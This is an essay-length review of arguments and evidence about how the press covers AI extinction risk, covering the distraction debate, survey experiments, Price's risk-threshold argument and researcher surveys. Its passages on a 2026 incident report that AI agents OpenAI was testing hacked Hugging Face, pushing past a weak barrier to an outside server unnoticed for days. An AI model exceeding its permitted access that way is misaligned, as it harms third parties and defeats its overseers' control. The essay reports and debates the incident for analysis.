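Bode's main complaint is that journalists reported a prediction as though it were news. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and offered no evidence, according to Bode, yet the *New York Times* presented the resignation as a rebellion that would "change everything". Ball made a similar point in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* in October 2026, arguing that journalists assumed the people building the technology must know best and hardly asked where their numbers came from. The presenter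 of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only reply "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the programme that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

That is a fair criticism of the interview even if Hubinger's figure is right, because viewers should hear what it is based on. Bode goes further and says the danger is not real. He also keeps describing the claim as a belief that software is becoming sentient, but the lines Ball quotes from Coxon's post concern "self-improving superintelligence" and do not mention awareness. Bode has added sentience to the claim, as some newspapers did with Hawking's warning in 2014, and so refutes a version that is easier to dismiss.

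The 2025 paper *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, none of its preconditions had appeared. According to the paper, no AI was improving itself or scheming against its makers, while job losses and concentrated power were already visible. It argues that the longer this lasts, the more sceptical people should become about catastrophe in the near future.

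Arguments that dismiss extinction risk by pointing to AI's limits become outdated quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Newport blames OpenAI's recklessness and still thinks superintelligence is many technical advances away. One of his readers replied that the best models scored at most 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of non-verbal reasoning, in early 2026 and had solved it completely by September. Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as enormous Magic 8 Balls, with no ability to reason, now looks wrong. These developments don't prove that AI will cause extinction, but sceptics now need reasons that don't depend on what AI cannot do.

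Newport's explanation of the hacking also complicates the complaint that extinction coverage distracts from present harms. He thinks people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. If he is right, a reporter has to cover the companies' beliefs about superintelligence to explain a harm that has already happened.

### The argument from limited attention

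The claim about attention could hold even if all executives were honest and all reporters careful. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the fullest case for it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), and they thought most of the people raising the alarm were sincere. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to care about, so if they all concentrate on rogue superintelligence, they will do less about surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

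Richards and colleagues also thought that rules written for one danger could make another harder to address. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, might help stop an uncontrollable system from spreading, but it might also make it harder for outsiders to inspect the models and easier for a few companies to dominate the market. They thought that putting extinction first weakens work on known harms, but that the reverse is not true.

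Such a shift could happen without anyone intending it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which people take "AI safety" to mean only preventing future catastrophes. Research on present harms would automatically rank lower, and governments would leave experts on those harms out of safety discussions. Companies could talk about safety while resisting rules that would work now. The definition could therefore redirect money and influence even if the public's concerns stayed the same.

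Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. Extinction is such a broad worry that it may lead people to examine many kinds of failure, including present ones. Even Richards and colleagues granted that talk of rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers to AI safety. Some trade-offs remain. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might reduce discrimination but do nothing about the danger from a superintelligence.

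Calling something a distraction also assumes that it matters less than whatever it displaces. If the chance of extinction is about 10%, moving attention towards it would be sensible. Richards and colleagues consider extinction extremely unlikely, so they would count the same shift as a loss. Researchers can measure whether attention shifts, but not whether the shift is a mistake.

### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

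Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They preregistered three online survey experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans surveyed in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

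Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. This kept the tone and political slant similar across the groups, so that differences in the answers would come from the subject matter.

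Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures.

- **Capability** was how likely people thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, an outcome.
- **Likelihood** was how probable they thought the outcome was within ten years.
- **Impact** was how significant it would be if it happened.

The first study used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about them separately in the second study and used all three measures in the third.

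The table shows the effects of reading the extinction headlines. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. With so many tests, some results will look significant by luck, so they also reported p-values adjusted for this.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
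|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
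| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing present harms. In the first study the rating for present harms rose, whereas distraction would have lowered it.

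One result fits the critics' view. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, perhaps because bias and misinformation seemed minor compared with extinction. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The result did not recur in the third study. The estimated effect there was slightly positive, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the earlier one is very unlikely among its participants. However, the third study was not an exact replication, because all of its participants were American, whereas half of those in the second study were British.

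Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that some of them were picturing something milder than human extinction.

People have drawn conclusions of very different strength from these results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concluded that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes stayed closer to the evidence in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, where she said only that discussion of long-run risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

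Five headlines are far less exposure than weeks of front pages, and the study doesn't show whether the effects lasted. Critics fear that a story about extinction will replace a story about bias, but the control group read no story at all. Because people rated each risk separately, they could also call both serious without choosing which to act on.

### Newsrooms, legislators and funders

People can stay worried about a problem while paying less attention to it. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the arrival of COVID-19 to test whether fear of one threat displaces fear of another. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry than to attention, so their participants might have remained just as concerned about biased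 AI while reading fewer articles about it. The comparison is loose, because a pandemic and the climate are separate subjects, while a single article about AI can cover both extinction and bias.

There is little sign that present harms had disappeared from news coverage by 2024. Allaham and colleagues compared their news articles with a repository of academic papers on AI risk and found that journalists put more emphasis on harms people can already see. Misuse by malicious actors was the second most common risk in the news and the third in the papers, and misinformation also ranked higher in the news. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cited work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found growing coverage of deepfakes, child safety, fraud and disruption to jobs. Neither finding rules out the possibility that present harms would have received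 still more coverage if editors had run fewer stories about extinction.

The most direct evidence on legislators and funders comes from a 2023 examination by Grunewald, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the side worried about extinction, looked at what happened after the burst of extinction coverage that spring.

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose afterwards. In a statistical model of the search data, greater interest in extinction was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and fewer searches for copyright. Grunewald called this weak evidence because some other event could have affected several of these searches at once.

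Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so any loss of interest might not have affected funding until later.

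Governments have varied in how much attention they give to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement alongside larger dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later focused on catastrophic risks, and only one of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects such as fairness and democracy. Swoboda and colleagues think it is natural for an international meeting to focus on global threats, much as climate summits give less time to local air pollution. They also cite California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Kayser-Bril's account of the EU suggests the reverse. Nobody knows what any of these politicians would have done if newspapers had ignored extinction.

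A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim. It treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

Lennard found it suspicious that technology executives began warning of extinction again just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. The timing may be deliberate, but opposition to present harms had already grown over three years when extinction was often in the news.

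## The view that coverage carries a warning the public needs

A third group thinks the press has taken the risk of human extinction from AI too lightly. Its members mostly accept that headlines are crude and that present harms are real. But they would rather newspapers worry readers needlessly about a danger that never arrives than ridicule one that does, because ridicule may help to stop anyone from preventing it.

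*Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2024), makes the most careful case of this kind, in response to the *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. Price objected to the editorial's readiness to dismiss the doomsday risk, not to its interest in present harms. He was not a neutral commentator, having been academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

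### Big bang, low bar

Price wanted a slogan that editors would remember as easily as "correlation is not causation". His slogan means that the greater the possible damage, the lower the threshold for taking a risk seriously.

1. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so its probability would have to be extremely small.
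3. Some of the leading scientists in AI think the probability is not that small, and nobody has shown that they are wrong.
4. No institution yet has the authority to judge the question, so influential publications share the responsibility for treating it carefully.

He concludes that a journal like *Nature* should not dismiss the risk.

The opening premise depends on how bad each kind of error would be. In an earlier version of the argument, Price and Connelly borrowed two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a failing heart is much worse than an unnecessary blood test. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks extinction is like the chest pain case, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to rule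 it out, including experts. He grants that both sides have major figures and does not say which is right.

His main illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Elastic seals in the booster rockets had failed after a freezing night. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had predicted such a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues spent hours arguing for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but after one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation and another asked whether they wanted him to launch in April, they overruled their engineers.

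Price concludes that people who dislike a warning tend to find fault with whoever gives it. He sees the same reaction in *Nature*'s suggestion that talk of extinction serves technology companies. He admits that the comparison with Boisjoly's warning is loose. Boisjoly had helped design the rocket, and the launch was the next morning. Nobody has designed a superintelligence, so nobody can know in the same way how one would fail.

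### How small a probability would do

NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price wants the risk from AI to be much lower than either figure and suggests commercial flying as a benchmark. He assumes 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk to the species.

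Flying is somewhat more dangerous than Price assumed. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about 1 in 4.8 million, and an average of six fatal accidents a year since 2021. This factor-of-two difference matters much less than Price's failure to say what corresponds to a flight. Humanity might build superintelligence only once, so "per flight" could mean per year, per AI model or once in history.

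Other industries set risk limits per unit of time, which makes the limits easier to apply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives two examples. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a given plant "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. American aviation rules set a limit of one per billion flight hours for failures that would bring down an aircraft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the same limits and adds that AI developers still measure their risks against inconsistent baselines.

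The table applies these limits to extinction. The last column multiplies each probability by eight billion to give the average number of deaths a year.

| Standard | Yearly chance of extinction at the limit | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plants, "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Aircraft design, if the world were one plane in the air all year | about 1 in 114,000 | about 70,000 |
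| British nuclear plants, "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Price's airline figure, if one year counts as one flight | 1 in 10 million | 800 |

All four are lenient by Price's own principle. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, one person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people together. The nuclear limits concern individual risk. If regulators scaled the aircraft rule by the number of lives at stake, starting from a plane with 200 people aboard, the permitted chance of extinction would fall to about 1 in 4.6 trillion a year.

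AI researchers' estimates are far above all of these limits. Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, a figure that Chua (2026), in *Is AI getting out of control?*, repeated for student readers. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, a hundred times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. Even the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5% within a hundred years, is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or five times that level.

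The argument works even for a sceptic who believes neither number. If a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Hubinger's 10% is right, and otherwise no danger, the reader's own estimate is 1 in 10,000 over the decade, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. That is still ten times the "broadly acceptable" limit. To get below the limit, the reader would have to be more than 99.99% sure that Hubinger is wrong. Few people can honestly claim that much confidence about a question on which experts disagree.

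### Tiny probabilities and large headlines

One worry is that the principle would forbid almost everything. Price imagines the exasperated NASA official asking whether the engineers want him to launch "never". Philosophers discuss a similar problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill trillions of people if you refuse. If every probability above zero counts, you would have to give in to any big enough threat, however unlikely. Price answers that people have to consider the expertise of whoever gives the warning, and that in the case of AI the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

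In the usual form of Pascal's mugging, a negligible probability matters only because the stakes are enormous. A 5% risk matters even when the stakes are smaller, since nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, however few passengers it carried. But the argument then depends on the estimates, and anyone can claim a probability of 10% without evidence. Price replies that risk managers always work with imprecise and contested judgements, and that nobody had run large trials on *Challenger* either. The reply is fair up to a point, but NASA could draw on earlier shuttle flights when judging the risk.

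Price's argument gives less support to the case for prominent coverage, because a risk can deserve investigation without justifying alarming headlines. An emergency room tests everyone with chest pain, but doctors don't tell all of them that they are having a heart attack. A false alarm on a front page does more harm than an unnecessary blood test, since readers may ignore the next warning and politicians may rush to pass a bad law.

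Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the idea that people need more evidence before risking a more harmful error. *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* argues that judgments about how harmful an error would be should play no part in public communication. Reporters have good reason to agree, because readers differ in how they weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the downsides of preventing it. A reporter who lowers the standard of evidence because extinction would be terrible makes that judgment for them.

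Price's case against *Nature* still holds, because he objects to dismissing the warnings. The editors could have called the danger speculative without describing the warnings as "fearmongering narratives". But a sober article on an inside page would also satisfy his principle. Defenders of front-page coverage need to add that nobody will deal with the danger until the public demands it, or that people have a right to a say in decisions that could kill them.

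### A sentence written for the news

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, believed that the public was not paying attention to the risk from AI, so it released the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with tackling other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

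The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk was short enough for reporters to print in full. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) did so, and noted that the statement's preamble was more than twice as long. The preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might "open up discussion" and make it widely known how many experts shared the concern. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the release, expressed hope that it would move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming odd.

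The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear weapons suited this purpose because governments already spent money on both, and readers in 2023 did not think of a pandemic as science fiction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that pandemics had not been "on the public's radar" before COVID-19, and that AI needed the kind of conversations nuclear scientists had held before the atomic bomb.

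The release also grouped the signatories by distinction, listing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three winners of the Turing Award (the highest honour in computing), the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the two most cited computer scientists. Readers who cannot assess an argument about misaligned goals can still assess such a list, and it made the concern hard to describe as fringe. The drawback was that DW focused its headline on the executives, whose warning was the easiest to suspect of being an advertisement.

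The centre's publicists exaggerated the warning before journalists did. Their headline announced a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the two dangers. The signatories had only asked for AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war, and a scientist could sign the statement while thinking nuclear war far more likely.

### The complaint that the press under-reacts

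Shakeel Hashim wrote in *The media reckons with AGI* that most journalists respond to the idea of artificial general intelligence with "an eyeroll and a scoff". He compared this with coverage of climate change. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that man-made warming was real and potentially catastrophic, but in Hashim's view the press then spent decades giving both sides equal weight even though the evidence favoured one. He wanted newsrooms to stop treating predictions of human-level AI as marketing stunts, to hire more people to cover AI, and to examine what such systems would mean for the police, the military and inequality.

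Hashim works at Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI, so he has an interest in seeing more of it, but he has a point about staffing. *The case for journalism on AI*, by one of his colleagues, cites his estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered the subject full-time. The climate comparison is weaker. Reporters who balanced Hansen against a handful of sceptics misrepresented what scientists thought, but AI researchers are divided about extinction, so a reporter who quotes both sides is describing the field accurately.

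When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hacking in July 2026, people who had warned of such events could cite a real one. In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, published in *Fortune*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote that people had "often shrugged off" earlier predictions of such events "as hypothetical or alarmist". Some security experts had told Kahn and Forlini that only a "Three Mile Island for AI", after the American nuclear accident of 1979, would push governments to act.

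Casey Newton thought many people were still not taking the incident seriously. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he responded to three ways of dismissing it.

- **It was a marketing stunt.** The company lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, and law enforcement became involved. Newton doubted that any publicity was worth that.
- **Software has no intentions.** A company can be responsible for what its models do and still not fully control them.
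- **The models were copying science fiction in their training data.** If stories about dangerous AI can make AI dangerous, that is a further reason to worry.

Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. His replies are good, but he was arguing mainly with hostile users of the social network Bluesky, who are poor evidence about the public and even weaker evidence about the press.

The press had reacted strongly. *Fortune* called the disclosure "terrifying", and SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* found that national outlets mostly followed the framing of OpenAI's press release. Several critics thought this was the real failure. Klonick (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Three months later, Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted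 its agents, which had followed a logical route to an outside server. Higgins added that panicked commentators had already done their damage. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) advised reporters not to make machines sound more human than they are.

These objections to the word "rogue" are sound, but they do less to weaken the warning itself. A system that logically pursues its task past a barrier its makers built badly is close to what Bostrom described, and he never supposed it would need to rebel. The complaint about under-reaction therefore fits what newsrooms did before July 2026 better than what they did afterwards.

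### The campaigners who would talk about jobs instead

People who want the public to act on extinction risk disagree about whether the press should lead with it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could end humanity and say that early warnings moved them to act, but they think they are unusual in this. They argue that lobbyists and officials decide policy on subjects to which voters give low priority, and that three years of prominent warnings had not raised AI's priority enough to change that. They give three psychological reasons for this.

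- **Mortality avoidance.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to what they already believe, so they may notice a message like "everyone dies" and then reject it.
- **Exponential growth bias.** People underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up, which makes a story of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic.
- **The self-reference effect.** People remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

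The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, looks like a counterexample, because its story about mass death affected opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many could remember the bombed cities of the Second World War.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that these explanations come from research on other subjects and that they have no direct experiment on AI. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give some reason to doubt the explanations. Extinction headlines made participants rate AI as more dangerous, which should not have happened if reminders of death made most people reject the message. But Trippenbach and colleagues care about whether people write to politicians, which is much harder than agreeing with a statement.

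Trippenbach and colleagues compare worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement but stayed very low overall, and the British government's summit in November 2023 had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports about people, two of them teenagers, who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the last of those reports, in August 2025. The researchers call such data illustrative, because searches are volatile and do not necessarily lead to lasting action.

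They also tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. The questions asked which message was most likely and which was least likely to make the person act, for example by signing a petition. This format made people choose, whereas a rating scale would have let them call every message important. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

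The ranking is useful to a campaigner with one leaflet to print, but it has limits.

- It is **relative**. A theme can come last and still persuade people, and the test did not measure whether anyone signed anything.
- It rests on **few messages**. A single badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme, so three different sentences about extinction might have done better.
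- It is **less uniform** than the summary of the paper claims. Existential risk was not the worst theme in every group, and among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth of six.

The polls in the paper also complicate its argument. About 60% of people in various surveys were concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's survey of roughly 10,000 people in five countries, in June 2025, 57% worried about jobs and 60% about relationships. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but fear of losing control does not look rare. In focus groups, people also rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

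Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about concrete harms will lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe. A law passed to protect children from chatbots might require independent audits and safety tests before release, and governments could later apply the same requirements to more dangerous systems. They admit that a campaign could instead get no further than age limits for chatbots. Hashim also has doubts about the plan. In *AI populism's safety problem*, he reported that safety advocates had clashed in North Carolina and California primaries with progressives who gave existential risk little weight. He thought a popular movement might still be the only way to get the subject heard, but wrote that the foundations of a coalition "look shaky".

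All the data in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* predate the events of 2026. The message test took place nine months before the hacking incident and almost a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore studied people who knew of loss of control mainly as a prediction, and campaigners cannot learn from the results how people respond once there is an incident to report. In September 2026, Linehan (2026) complained in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate left people without enough answers.

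## Where distortion enters between scholar and reader

A claim about AI risk often passes through several people before it reaches a reporter, though critics of the coverage usually blame reporters for distorting it. Researchers have traced this kind of distortion most thoroughly in health news, by comparing stories with the press releases and scientific papers behind them. They found that much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases.

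### Exaggeration in press releases

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research that twenty leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and with 668 news stories that followed. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the paper did, presenting a correlation as a cause, and applying research on animals or cells to people.

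The study ranked causal claims on a seven-step scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than the paper's.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The table shows both sets of results.

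| Kind of exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Correlation presented as cause | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 19.7 |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
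| Animal or cell research applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56.1 |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

In 2011, 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when the release had been faithful to the paper. The odds of overstatement were about 4.3 to 1 in the first case and 0.2 to 1 in the second, an odds ratio of about 20.

Press officers share responsibility for exaggeration with scientists and reporters. Universities rarely send out a release without the scientists' approval, so Sumner and colleagues assigned most of the responsibility to the scientists. When a release had no exaggeration, reporters still added some in 10% to 18% of the 2011 stories.

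Neither study proves that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some papers may lead press officers and reporters to make the same mistake independently. But reporters clearly use the releases, since almost 64% of the British stories from 2011 copied a quotation from one.

The link for advice disappeared in the second study, probably because advice is hard to code. For example, if a study found that chocolate might be good for the heart, a press officer who added a warning not to eat too much of it would count as exaggerating. Bratton and colleagues think exaggeration of animal research fell because many universities signed an agreement to be open about such research. Some had previously avoided mentioning animals so as not to reveal where their laboratories were, so the drop may have had little to do with hype.

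Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases that overstated causation led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second sample, the figures were 57% and 56%. A Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite, however, found exaggerated releases about 1.5 times as likely to reach the news, though its margin of error ran from almost no effect to a doubling.

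Bratton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose among press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither difference affected their choices, and they most often cited the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience as their reasons. If working reporters choose the same way, a story about human extinction should not need exaggeration to get into the news.

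### Caveats and outside experts

Scientists often fear that a caveat will put reporters off or that reporters will cut it. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, tested both fears using 534 press releases from leading journals along with the university releases from 2011. Only about 15% of the releases contained a caveat, such as a statement that the study could not show causation.

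Caveats did not seem to reduce coverage. Of the releases with a caveat about a causal claim, 63% led to a story, compared with 47% of those without one. Stories were also more likely to include a caveat when the release did (46%, compared with 10% when it did not). Releases with caveats may have differed in other ways that explain the extra coverage, and reporters might start to ignore caveats if every release had one.

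Another possible safeguard is for the reporter to call someone who did not work on the study. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, combined the British stories from 2011 with Dutch ones from 2015 and found that only about 7% quoted an independent expert. Of those that did, 13% overstated a cause, compared with 28% of the rest. This difference depends on about seven articles, because only 46 of the stories they could assess quoted an independent expert. Six of the 46 exaggerated, whereas about 13 would have done so at the rate of the other stories. Reporters who call an outsider may also have more time to get the story right, which could explain some of the difference.

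New quotations in general made no difference, and most of them came from the studies' authors. But authors can correct a story if asked the right question. A Dutch press release and the news stories based on it claimed that creative jobs protect against Parkinson's disease. When the newspaper *De Volkskrant* called one of the researchers, she explained that cause and effect might be reversed.

### What survives retelling

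Conversation is harder to study than news because it leaves no text to compare. Psychologists imitate it with diffusion chains, which work like the children's game of telephone. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used ten-person chains to study the spread of information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each chain learned about its benefits and harms and told a second, who told a third, and so on.

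When people passed messages about triclosan from one person to the next, the messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended up with different messages. People's sense of how dangerous triclosan was got passed on more reliably than the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already thought, which influenced the next person. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases grew more extreme even when the original message contradicted them.

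Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether information about frightening subjects changes more as people pass it on. They gave people balanced information about either nuclear power, which many people dread, or food additives, which few do. The messages contained more negative statements the more times they were passed on, especially when they were about nuclear power. Showing the original text to some of the later participants did not remove the bias.

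People are likely to dread extinction by AI because it would be fatal, involuntary and beyond anyone's control. If the same pattern holds, a balanced account of superintelligence will lose its hopeful half as people pass it on. But neither experiment was about AI, and the effect in the triclosan experiment could also work in the opposite direction, since someone who thinks the subject is science fiction may pass on a serious warning as a joke.

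### "Half of AI researchers"

In *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that humans would go extinct because of their inability to control AI. According to the transcript at The Singju Post, they compared this to boarding a plane when half of the engineers who made it say there is a 10% chance that everyone will go down.

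The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In 2023 it repeated the survey with people who had published in six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 (15%) replied that time.

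Both surveys included several questions about catastrophe. For one question, respondents assumed that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents different wordings of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

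| What people estimated | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
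| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The talk's claim matches the question about control. A median of 10% means at least half of respondents answered 10% or more. However, the speakers left out disempowerment, so they counted researchers who expected humanity to survive under the rule of machines as expecting extinction.

The claim also rested on only 162 answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the number was small because the organisers had randomly assigned each question to only some of the participants, not because the others had refused to answer. In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. That year, 661 people answered the question about control, and the median was again 10%.

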